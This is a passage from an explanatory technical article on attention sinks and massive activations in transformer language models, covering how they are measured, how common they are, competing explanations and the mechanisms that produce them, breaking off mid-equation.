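# How attention sinks and massive activations distort the reading of attention patterns

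## What are attention sinks and massive activations?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and moves information between them by attention, an operation that gives pairs of tokens a weight between 0 and 1. These weights are easy to extract and plot, so people often read them as a record of which words a model used. Two regularities distort that reading. In most trained transformers, a large part of the attention goes to a single token, usually the first one in the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this token an attention sink. The same token usually also has massive activations, which are one or a few numbers in its internal vector that are thousands of times larger than the typical one.

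### The arithmetic of an attention head

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. In LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta on which much of this research relies, $d$ is 4,096. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from it and adds that update to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. In most current models, both blocks begin by rescaling their input to a standard size (normalisation). $x_j$ denotes the rescaled vector of the token at position $j$.

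The attention block holds several attention heads that work in parallel, 32 per layer in LLaMA2-7B. Each head has its own learned matrices, and three of them turn $x_j$ into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_j = x_j W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V .$$

To settle how much token $i$ takes from token $j$, the head multiplies the query of $i$ with the key of $j$ (a dot product) and divides by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the length of these shorter vectors. That gives a score $s_{ij}$. A function called softmax then converts the scores into attention weights:

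$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(s_{il})} .$$

The sum stops at $i$ because the causal mask keeps a model that is learning to predict the next token from seeing ahead. Each token's attention weights are positive and sum to 1, so a head must always attend to something. The first token can attend only to itself, so $a_{11} = 1$.

Because the softmax exponentiates scores, a moderate lead in score becomes a very large lead in weight. Suppose that in a text of 64 tokens, the last token's score for the first token is 5 higher than its scores for the other 63, which are all equal. Since $e^5$ is about 148, the first token gets a weight of 148/(148 + 63), or 0.70, and every other token gets less than 0.005.

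What the head finally adds to the residual stream of token $i$ is a weighted sum:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(x_j W_V W_O) .$$

$W_O$ is the head's output matrix, which maps the short value vector back to the full length $d$. The bracket is the projected value vector of token $j$, which is what the head would output if it attended only to $j$. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026), like most papers, sums over the plain values $v_j$ and applies the output matrix afterwards, which gives the same result because the operation is linear. The bracketed form shows each token's contribution separately as a number $a_{ij}$ times a vector, whereas an attention map shows only the number.

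### The attention map and how people read it

An attention map is the grid of all $a_{ij}$ for one head and one text. The cell in row $i$ and column $j$ shows how much token $i$ attends to token $j$, usually by how dark or bright it is. People usually read the map cell by cell. If a pronoun's row has a large weight in the column of a name, they conclude that this head connects the two. LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 1,024 maps for one text, so people pick out a few heads or average over many.

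*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) shows four typical attention maps from Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on exam questions. In one head of layer 31, nearly all the attention falls in the first column, forming the vertical stripe that marks a sink. A head in layer 33 puts its weight on the diagonal, so every token attends to itself. A head in layer 2 spreads attention almost evenly, and one in layer 12 has a few scattered bright cells. A sink also changes how the rest of the map looks, because each row sums to 1. If the first token gets 0.9, the other tokens in that row share 0.1, and a cell of 0.05 is half of all the attention that did not go to the sink.

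### Attention sinks

The term "attention sink" comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023), although studies of BERT, an older language model, had already described heads that concentrate their attention on separator tokens. A chatbot that runs for a long time has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and the obvious way to save memory is to keep only the recent ones. The paper tested this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, keeping only the latest 1,024. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was 5,158. When the model kept the first four tokens of the book plus the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40.

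To check whether the content of those four tokens mattered, Xiao and colleagues replaced them with line breaks, and perplexity rose only to 5.60. So the tokens mattered almost entirely because of their position. They also averaged attention scores in Llama-2-7B over 256 short sentences. In the two lowest layers, attention went mostly to recent tokens, and in all the layers above, it went mostly to the first token. The sink can include more than one token, however. With Llama-2-7B and a larger memory, restoring one initial token reduced perplexity from 3,360 to 11.88, and restoring four reduced it to 9.59. Restoring more than four brought little further improvement.

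"A large share of attention" needs a number before anyone can count sinks. The most common measure is due to Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, and it has two steps. For a text of $T$ tokens, take one head and average the attention that token $k$ receives from itself and from every token after it:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} a_{ik} .$$

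For the first token, this is the mean of the first column. The measure is then the share of all heads in the model for which $\alpha_k$ exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. Gu and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and texts of 64 tokens. At that length, a head that spread its attention evenly would give the first token an average of about 0.07, so the threshold is roughly four times that. They concede that 0.3 has no principled justification. The measure also tends to fall as texts get longer, so two figures are comparable only at equal length.

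On this measure, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B have a sink at the first token, compared with 92% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in GPT2-XL. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chat model, changes these figures little in the LLaMA models. In LLaMA3-8B, 91% of heads still have the sink when the text is a meaningless sequence of random tokens. But if the text is a single token repeated throughout, the figure for the LLaMA models drops to zero. In these models, identical tokens at the start of a text have identical internal vectors, so nothing distinguishes the first token and attention spreads over all of them.

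Other papers measure sinks differently, so their figures are not interchangeable. Kim and colleagues divide the column total by the full length of the text, which gives the same average as Gu's formula for the first token but a smaller one for later tokens. Some papers report this average, while others report the share of heads in which it exceeds a threshold, so the same model can have 47% on the first measure and over 90% on the second. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token whose column total exceeds the mean column total by some large factor, such as 1,000. Every row sums to 1, so the mean column total is always 1, and no token can pass a threshold of 1,000 in a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens, such as Gu's 64-token texts.

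The survey also requires that the token carry little information. That condition is questionable in a definition, because researchers disagree about whether a sink token contributes anything to a head's output, and the answer has to come from measurement. It is safer to define a sink as a token that receives a large share of most other tokens' attention, regardless of its meaning.

### Massive activations

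Attention sinks occur in the attention weights inside heads, while massive activations occur in the residual stream. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the second term and a deliberately loose criterion for it. A single coordinate of a token's vector counts as a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude in that layer's output.

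In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest reported values are 2,622 and 1,547, while the median is 0.2, so the largest is about 13,000 times the median. Such values always appear in the same two of the 4,096 coordinates, 1415 and 2533. For a short sentence, a layer's output contains about 40,000 numbers, of which at most four are massive. Their size hardly depends on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, whereas coordinates of ordinary size have a standard deviation larger than their mean. Massive activations appear abruptly in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant up to layer 30 and shrink at the very end. Although there are so few of them, the model stops working if they are set to zero.

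Other models of that generation also have massive activations, but in different coordinates. LLaMA2-13B has values of 1,264 and 781 in coordinates 2100 and 4743. The largest value reaches 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B and more than 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B.

The coordinates are fixed for each model, but the tokens that carry the large values differ between models, and Sun and colleagues sort models by this into three classes:

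- The first token only: LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2.
- The first token and the first strong delimiter, a period or a line break: LLaMA2-7B and its chat version. This is where the count of four comes from, two coordinates in each of two tokens. A text with neither a period nor a line break has only two massive activations.
- The first token, delimiters including commas, and certain words of weak meaning such as "and", "from" and "of": LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2.

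The classes matter for reading attention maps because attention concentrates on the tokens that carry massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, it concentrates on exactly two such tokens from layer 3 onwards, so deleting the first column of the map still leaves a sink at the first period. In a model of the last class, several sinks may remain, and some of them will look like ordinary words.

Massive activations, which are large for very few tokens, can be confused with outlier features (or outlier dimensions), an older term for coordinates that are large for many tokens. Sun and colleagues applied the established test for outlier features (a magnitude above 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and 6% of the tokens, in most texts) and found 10 such coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of them matched the coordinates of the massive activations. However, *Understanding the Importance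 of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses "massive activations" for large values that occur in every token of the Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models, which is closer to the meaning of outlier features.

### How common both are in recent models

Most models of 2025 and 2026 still have both. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 24 recent open models over 5,000 texts and report that 20 of them meet Sun's criterion. They compare each large value with the median of the same token's vector. A selection of their figures, with the ratios worked out:

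| Model | Largest value | Median in the same token | Ratio | Counted as massive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,300 | yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,200 | yes |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | 5,600 | yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,800 | yes |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 167 | 0.225 | 740 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 570 | no |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 | no |
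| Gemma-2-2B | 2,992 | 50.5 | 59 | yes |

Two of the twenty, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-2-2B, have ratios below 1,000 based on the printed numbers, so 18 is the more cautious count. The phenomenon is widespread on either count, and the absolute values have grown far beyond those of LLaMA2-7B. Model size alone does not explain these values, since Qwen3-30B-A3B peaks at 1,512, about 1/23 of the peak in the conventional Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward parameters for each token.

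Whether a token develops massive activations depends much more on its position than on its identity. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, a separate group at New York University (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) put every token in the vocabulary of seven Llama and Qwen models at position one. In each model, more than 98% of the tokens developed massive activations there, but the same tokens rarely did so later in a text.

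Attention sinks are also common. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found sinks and massive activations emerging together in models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied Gu's measure to newer models and found sinks in 94% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 87% in Mistral-7B-v0.3. Text given to either model normally starts with a special beginning-of-sequence token (BOS). Without it, the share falls only to 89% in Llama but to 2% in Mistral. Whether an experimenter finds sinks in a model can therefore depend on whether the input included this token.

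Further sinks can form deeper in the network. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) locates the primary sink of Qwen3-4B at layer 6 and secondary ones at layer 16, while Llama-3.1-8B has no secondary sinks on the same texts. In models that take images, parts of the image can also act as sinks. According to *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B has about four visual sinks per image, and at the layer where they are strongest they receive 66% of the attention that goes to the image. InternVL3-8B, which builds on the older Qwen2.5, has no visual sinks.

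The clearest exceptions are models whose developers set out to avoid sinks. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which a learned gate on the output of each head cut the average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Qwen3-Next uses this gate, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) also describes it in Qwen3.5. The gate may explain why three of the four models that failed Sun's criterion in Chen's survey belong to the Qwen3.5 family, though Chen and colleagues make no claim about the cause. OpenAI's gpt-oss models instead learn a bias that absorbs surplus attention, yet gpt-oss-20b has some of the largest massive activations in the table above.

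## Why do models send attention to a token that says little?

The most common explanation of sinks is that, in ordinary softmax attention, a head needs an uninformative token to attend to when it should add little to the residual stream. The gate in Qwen3-Next and the learned bias in gpt-oss both let a head add little without such a token. A second explanation is that sinks keep the vectors of different tokens from becoming too alike. Neither explains by itself why the sink is usually the first token, which has more to do with the causal mask.

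### Attention weights have to sum to 1

Many heads perform a function that is needed at only a few tokens. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise the head has nothing to do, but it cannot set all its attention weights to zero because they have to sum to 1. If it spread them evenly over 64 tokens, it would add the average of 64 projected value vectors to the residual stream, which later layers would have to treat as noise. Instead, it attends to BOS, which has the shortest value vector in the text, so it adds very little. The apostrophe has the longest value vector, so the head adds a lot when it attends to one.

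Xiao and colleagues gave this sum-to-one explanation in 2023, and the survey by Su and colleagues describes it as widely discussed. The argument shows only that a sink would be convenient. Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that a sink is unavoidable for one kind of task.

In this task, every text starts with a BOS token whose vector is always the same. One later token, at a random position $j$, carries a trigger mark, and all tokens except BOS carry random content from a continuous distribution. At the trigger, the model must output the mean of the tokens from position 2 to $j$. Everywhere else, it must output zero. The theorem states that for any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ there is an error level $\eta > 0$ such that every single-layer softmax model with a worst-case error of at most $\eta$ satisfies, with probability at least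 $1-\delta$,

$$a_{i1} \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } i \ne j .$$

In other words, a nearly perfect model must give almost all its attention to BOS at every position except the trigger. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a nearly perfect model gives some ordinary token a substantial weight at a position where the output should be zero.
2. The model must then map that token's vector to a value close to zero. (Several large values could also cancel one another, but Ran-Milo rules this out by moving to shorter texts, where the remaining tokens' weights can only be larger.)
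3. Since the content is random and continuous, the model must do this to a whole range of tokens, including two that differ in a single content coordinate.
4. Now put each of these two tokens directly before the trigger. The correct means differ, but the model's outputs are nearly the same apart from what the trigger itself contributes, because both tokens have values close to zero. So the model is not nearly perfect after all.

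BOS escapes this argument because it never counts towards the mean, so the model can give it a value of zero and lose nothing.

Ran-Milo also shows that the normalisation causes the sink. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to 1, and a one-layer ReLU model can solve the task perfectly with no attention on BOS. When trained on 16-token versions of the task, the softmax model gave BOS a weight close to 1 at every non-trigger position, while the ReLU model gave it almost none.

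The proof's assumptions limit how far it applies to real language models. The theorems cover models with one head per layer and without residual connections or feed-forward blocks, and the task requires an output of zero at all positions but one. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one position. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer had no sink. The proof shows that softmax attention needs a sink to do this task, but it doesn't explain why almost every head in LLaMA3-8B has one, unless nearly all of them do something similar.

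### Training models without the constraint

Gu and colleagues tested the role of normalisation in actual language models. They trained LLaMA-style models of about 60 million parameters on 5 billion tokens, changing one feature at a time, and used their usual measure to count the heads with a sink. One variant used sigmoid attention, which maps each score to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores, so all of a token's weights can be close to zero at once.

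| Attention in each head | Heads with a sink at the first token | Heads with a sink at the added key | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.18% | – | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, weights rescaled to sum to 1 | 30.24% | – | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, weights left as they are | 0.44% | – | 3.70 |
| Softmax with an added key whose value is zero | 0.00% | 73.34% | 3.72 |
| Softmax with an added value but no added key | 17.53% | – | 3.73 |

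The two sigmoid rows are the most informative because they differ only in whether the attention weights sum to 1. Gu and colleagues rescaled the unnormalised model's attention weights after training so that they could apply the same measure to both. The result also holds in models with 1 billion parameters, where 45.11% of heads had a sink with softmax and 2.46% had one with unnormalised sigmoid attention. The loss was slightly worse with sigmoid, at 3.10 against 3.07. These models are small by current standards, and Gu and colleagues claim only that sinks stem "at least partially" from the normalisation.

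The added key belongs to no token and its value is fixed at zero, so a head can attend to it without adding anything to its output. The heads use it as a sink instead of the first token. When Gu and colleagues fixed the value at longer and longer vectors rather than zero, the sink moved back to the first token. With the longest vector they tried in one direction, only 1.5% of heads had a sink at the added key and 26% had one at the first token. A place for surplus attention is thus useful to these models only if it adds little that they cannot undo. Whether the sinks of ordinary models add as little is a separate question.

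Sinks also depend on successful training. In the standard run of 20,000 steps, they appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and became more common afterwards. They disappeared when the training data was cut to a small fraction of the 5 billion tokens. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, raised the share of heads with a sink from 15% with no penalty to 41% at a strength of 0.5. At a strength of 5, the model learned poorly and had almost no sinks.

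### Sinks and over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues accept that sinks let heads switch off, and ask why a model would need so many heads to be off. They answer that this limits over-mixing. Attention replaces part of each token's vector with an average over other tokens, and many layers of averaging make the vectors alike. In a simplified transformer without residual connections or nonlinear functions, the differences between tokens shrink exponentially with depth.

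To measure mixing, they ask how much a small change to the input vector of token $i$ alters the vector of token $j$ after $L$ layers. With $r_j^{(\ell)}$ for the vector of token $j$ after layer $\ell$, they derive the bound

$$\left\| \frac{\partial r_j^{(L)}}{\partial r_i^{(0)}} \right\| \le C^L \sum_{k_1, \dots, k_{L-1}} \bar a^{(L)}_{j k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar a^{(2)}_{k_2 k_1}\, \bar a^{(1)}_{k_1 i} .$$

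The sum covers every route a change can take from $i$ to $j$, passing through one token per layer. Each $\bar a$ is the attention weight between two tokens, summed over the heads, plus a small term for a token that keeps its own information. $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change.

Suppose a model has one head per layer and the first token receives 0.8 of every later token's attention. The other tokens then share 0.2, so a route that jumps between ordinary tokens in three successive layers contributes at most $0.2^3$, or 0.008. Routes through the first token contribute nothing, because the first token never attends to token $i$ and so cannot relay a change in it. This is only an upper bound, and it treats the attention weights as fixed even though a change in the input would also alter them. Sinks therefore lower the maximum amount of mixing between tokens, but whether mixing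 would otherwise do harm is an empirical question.

One prediction is that models trained on longer texts have more sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. The models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks. The share of heads with a sink rose with text length and then levelled off, while validation losses stayed similar. Similarly, Gu and colleagues found that sinks did not form when each token could attend only a short distance back.

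Larger models should also have more sinks. In the LLaMA 3.1 family, the share of heads that give BOS at least 0.8 of their attention on average is 45.97% in the 8B model, 73.49% in the 70B model and 78.29% in the 405B model. These models have 32, 80 and 126 layers, so the trend fits the idea that deeper models need more inactive heads. But Gu and colleagues compared sizes within five model families and found a clear increase in only one, Pythia. Their lower threshold of 0.3 may explain part of the disagreement. At that threshold, the share is already about 92% in both LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, which leaves little room for an increase.

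The over-mixing account also implies that BOS has no special role apart from its position. Pre-training usually joins documents into one long stream and cuts it into chunks of equal length, a procedure called packing, so a chunk can start in the middle of a document. Barbero and colleagues trained models on 30 billion tokens with several packing arrangements and then tested them with and without BOS. A selection of the results:

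| Training arrangement | Test text | Heads with a first-token sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention across documents, no fixed BOS | without BOS | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Attention across documents, BOS at the start of every chunk | with BOS | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Same | without BOS | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Attention within each document, BOS before every document | with BOS | 83.33% | 2.67 |
| Same | without BOS | 50.24% | 2.68 |

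A sink forms at the first token even if the model was trained without a BOS token fixed there. But a model trained with BOS always in first position comes to depend on it, and without BOS the sink vanishes and the model predicts very badly. This may be why Mistral-7B-v0.3 loses nearly all its sinks without BOS while Llama-3.1-8B keeps most of them.

The same result weakens the most direct test of the account. Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further to other tokens' vectors when they removed BOS. Without BOS, the final vectors of all tokens also lay closer to their mean, especially in long prompts. But a model that depends on BOS may malfunction without it, and a malfunctioning model could mix information between tokens more for reasons unrelated to its sinks. A cleaner comparison would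 need two models that predict equally well, one with sinks and one without.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues provide a measurement without this problem, though it is weaker evidence. Their mixing score is low if tokens concentrate their attention on single tokens and high if they spread it widely. In several models, the score falls from 0.70–0.75 to 0.3–0.4 after the first few layers, at about the depth where sinks appear. But a sink lowers this score by definition, as does a head in which every token attends to itself, so the score cannot show that the purpose of sinks is to prevent over-mixing.

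### Why the first token?

Under the causal mask, the first token is the only one that every other token can attend to. It attends only to itself, so no other token alters its vector. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, treats attention as a graph in which the first token sends information to all positions and receives none, and argues that this makes it a natural anchor for surplus attention. Because its vector depends only on its own identity and position, heads in later layers can learn to recognise it reliably. Heads can do this even without positional encodings, which mark each token's place in the sequence. In a model that Gu and colleagues trained without them, 20% of heads still had a sink at the first token.

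Being visible to all the tokens being processed is not enough to make a token a sink. When Gu and colleagues limited attention to a sliding window, tokens far into the text could no longer attend to the first token. The earliest token in their window typically did not become a sink instead, presumably because it already contained information from the tokens before it and resembled any other token.

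The first position is not strictly required either, as several of Gu's training runs show:

- With the same token always in second or third position, the sink moved to that token.
- With a random token in first position, the sink stayed there and became more common, at 27% of heads. The token's content was useless for prediction, so this run supports the view that meaning plays no part.
- With random tokens in the first two positions, 14% of heads had the sink at the second token and only 2% at the first.
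- With a prefix of five tokens that the model did not have to predict, a single sink formed somewhere within the prefix.

The causal mask makes the first token the easiest one to use as a sink, but the training data and the loss can shift the sink to another early token. The mask does not explain why the second of two random tokens should become the sink, and Gu and colleagues give no detailed reason.

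Sinks also occur in models that have no causal mask, such as BERT. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found them in vision transformers, which split an image into patches and have no causal mask either. In DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, the sink in early layers is a special summary token called CLS, and in deeper layers it shifts to ordinary patches. So the mask explains where sinks form in language models, but something else must explain why models have them. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* shows that in language models, secondary sinks start to appear at later tokens in the layers where the BOS sink is weakest, which suggests that they compensate for its weakness.

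Mamba models, which are not transformers, process text with a running internal state and have no softmax attention. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) applies the 0.3 threshold to the channels of Falcon-Mamba-7B and reports a first-token sink that strengthens with depth, whereas Ran-Milo cites Mamba models as an example of models without sinks. If the finding holds up, processing text from left to right may be enough to give the first token a dominant role, even with no surplus attention to dispose of. However, the measure was built for softmax weights, so a high score in a Mamba channel may not mean the same thing.

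### How GPT-2 builds its sink

These explanations concern what a sink is good for and where it forms. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, ask which parts of a trained model produce it. They study the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, whose heads add a learned constant $b_Q$ to every query. If $h_j$ is the vector of token $j$ that enters the head, the score that token $i$ gives to token $j$ then includes the term

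$$\Delta_j = b_Q \,(h_j W_K)^\top ,$$

which does not depend on $i$. A large $\Delta_j$ therefore raises the score for token $j$ from every position at once, and in most deeper layers $\Delta_1$ is far larger than the rest.

The causal chain starts with the positional encoding of position one. The feed-forward block of the first layer turns this encoding into a vector with massive activations in three coordinates (138, 378 and 447). The key matrices of later layers then map that vector to a key that points in nearly the same direction as $b_Q$. To test this chain, Ran-Milo and colleagues disabled one part at a time on 300 texts of 40 tokens, covering prose, mathematics and code. They measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of each text to the first token in layers 4 to 11.

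| Intervention | Attention on the first token | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set $b_Q$ to zero | 0.251 | 45% |
| Give position one the encoding of position two | 0.017 | 3% |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions one and two | 0.035 | 6% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 | 50% |
| Zero the three matching columns of the key matrices | 0.367 | 65% |
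| Zero three random columns of the key matrices | 0.563 | 100% |
| Blank out the first token's word vector | 0.561 | 99.7% |

The last row confirms that the first token's identity does not matter in GPT-2. The rows for $b_Q$ and the key columns also show that the chain is incomplete, since much of the sink remains without them. Ran-Milo and colleagues attribute the remainder to secondary contributors they did not identify.

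Each part of the circuit is also missing from at least one other model that has sinks. Many models have no query bias, and other studies found sinks in transformers without feed-forward blocks and in transformers without positional encodings. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single circuit produces all sinks and that training builds one from whatever components the architecture provides. A fix that targets one component may therefore fail in another model, or training may recreate the sink using other components.

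Different circuits can still have the same effect on the scores. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is unusually short but points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which is enough to give it the highest score. Sun and colleagues at New York University lengthened the query and key vectors in each head from 8 to 128 numbers and found that the share of sinks rose at every step. They suggest that longer vectors make it easier to separate the sink's key from all others.

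### Where the explanations agree and differ

On both the sum-to-one and the over-mixing account, a sink reduces how much information a head moves between tokens, and the sink token need not be relevant to the text. A weight of 0.9 on the first token is therefore poor evidence that the model used that token's meaning.

The sigmoid experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations, because a head whose weights are unnormalised can lower them all at once, which both removes surplus attention and limits mixing. Text length and depth are more informative. Ran-Milo's theorem applies to texts of only four tokens and to a single layer, where over-mixing through repeated averaging cannot arise, and the trained one-layer models had nearly complete sinks at 16 tokens. Over-mixing is therefore not necessary for a sink. Yet the language models that Barbero and colleagues trained on 128-token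 texts had almost no sinks, which the sum-to-one argument alone does not explain. A little noise from idle heads may be harmful only in long texts, but no experiment has tested this directly.

The accounts also differ on what the sink's value vector should look like. If the sink's purpose is to switch a head off, its projected value vector must be close to zero. A sink that only limits the mixing of tokens could pass on a substantial vector, because, as Fesser and colleagues point out, adding the same vector to every token leaves the differences between tokens unchanged.

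## How do massive activations produce a sink, and can either occur alone?

In GPT-2, an early feed-forward block gives the first token massive activations, and the key matrices of later layers turn these into a key that attracts attention. Sun and colleagues at New York University found a similar sequence in Llama and Qwen models, then trained their own models to test which steps are necessary for a sink. Massive activations help form sinks in ordinary models, but sinks can also form without them, and there is evidence that sinks also help cause massive activations.

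### How the extreme values enter and leave the residual stream

In the New York study, Sun and colleagues count blocks rather than layers. Each layer has an odd-numbered attention block followed by an even-numbered feed-forward block. The researchers call the blocks where massive activations enter step-up blocks and those where they disappear step-down blocks. They call a token that carries massive activations a spike token. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 64 blocks, the step-up block is block 4 (layer 2) and the step-down block is block 62 (layer 31). In Qwen3-8B, which has 72 blocks, the step-up block is block 14 (layer 7) and the step-down blocks are blocks 70 and 72 (layers 35 and 36).

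No block in between has to maintain the values. If $h^{(m)}$ is a token's residual stream as it enters block $m$, and $F_m$ is what the block computes from it, then

$$h^{(i+1)} = h^{(1)} + \sum_{m=1}^{i} F_m\big(\mathrm{norm}(h^{(m)})\big).$$

A large number that block 4 adds therefore stays in the sum until a later block subtracts it. The middle blocks barely change the massive activations, because the values they add to these coordinates are 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The step-down blocks then add values of about the same size as the massive activations, with the opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that massive activations emerge in a single layer across several model families, and that the token's vector barely changes direction afterwards.

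### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

The feed-forward block in Llama and Qwen models, known as SwiGLU, multiplies two transformed copies of its input entry by entry:

$$F(x) = \big(\mathrm{SiLU}(x W_{\text{gate}}) \odot (x W_{\text{up}})\big)\, W_{\text{down}} .$$

SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. For spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that it has so little effect that one can leave it out. Every intermediate number is then a product of two weighted sums of the same input. With $g_i$ and $u_i$ for the $i$-th columns of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, output coordinate $k$ becomes

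$$F(x)_k \approx x\, U_k\, x^\top, \qquad U_k = \sum_i (W_{\text{down}})_{ik}\; g_i u_i^\top .$$

For most coordinates, the matrix $U_k$ is small. For the coordinates that carry massive activations it is exceptionally large, but only in the step-up and step-down blocks. There, $W_{\text{down}}$ has a few very large entries, and the matching $g_i$ and $u_i$ point in nearly the same direction. As a result, a single eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of the symmetric part of $U_k$ outweighs all the others. If $s$ is the unit vector that belongs to it, then

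$$F(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(x \cdot s)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\, \cos^2(x, s),$$

where the last step uses the fact that the normalised input has length $\sqrt d$. A token with a cosine of 0.9 to $s$ gets $0.81\,\lambda_k d$, while a token with a cosine of 0.05 gets $0.0025\,\lambda_k d$, which is 324 times less. The direction $s$ is nearly the same for all massive coordinates of a model, so they all become large together, and the ratios between them stay fixed because they depend only on the $\lambda_k$.

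The first token can come to point along $s$ because it attends only to itself, so an attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. Training can shape this map so that it turns almost any token towards $s$. A later token receives a mixture that changes with the text, so it is unlikely to align with $s$ in the same way. The few tokens that don't develop massive activations in first position are mostly rare characters whose embeddings (their initial vectors) barely changed during training. Periods and line breaks can also align with $s$ because several early heads make them attend mainly to themselves, much as the first token does. This explanation also fits the absence of sinks in LLaMA models when a text repeats a single token, since every position should then align with $s$ equally.

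SwiGLU makes massive activations appear suddenly, but models develop them without it too. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and replaced the feed-forward blocks. The largest activation was 3,818 with SwiGLU and 3,369 with GeLU, an older type of block. It was 688 with a single linear map and 637 with extra attention blocks instead of feed-forward blocks, and in these two models the values built up over several layers. Sinks appeared in 59% to 74% of heads in the three modified models, compared with 46% in the SwiGLU model.

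### What normalisation does to a spike token

For the normalisation before each block, Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which sets the length of every vector to $\sqrt d$:

$$\mathrm{norm}(h) = \sqrt d\;\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert} .$$

After normalization, no coordinate can exceed $\sqrt d$, which is 64 in LLaMA2-7B, so later blocks never receive a value in the thousands. (Each coordinate is then multiplied by a learned scale, which the next weight matrix can absorb.)

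Suppose a token in that model has massive activations of 2,600 and 1,500, and its other 4,094 coordinates are all about 0.2. The vector's length is about 3,002, nearly all of it due to the two large values. Normalisation scales those values to 55.4 and 32.0 and the other coordinates to about 0.004, whereas a typical coordinate in an ordinary token would be around 1. So normalisation almost erases everything about the token except its two massive activations. Another token with massive activations only a third as large, in the same ratio, would also have 55.4 and 32.0 in those places after normalisation. In LLaMA2-7B, the vectors of different spike tokens differ before the step-up block but have cosines close to 1 with one another after it.

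A nearly constant input gives a nearly constant key. If $C$ is the set of massive coordinates, the key of a spike token, before any positional encoding, is

$$k \approx \sum_{c \in C} \mathrm{norm}(h)_c\,(W_K)_{c} ,$$

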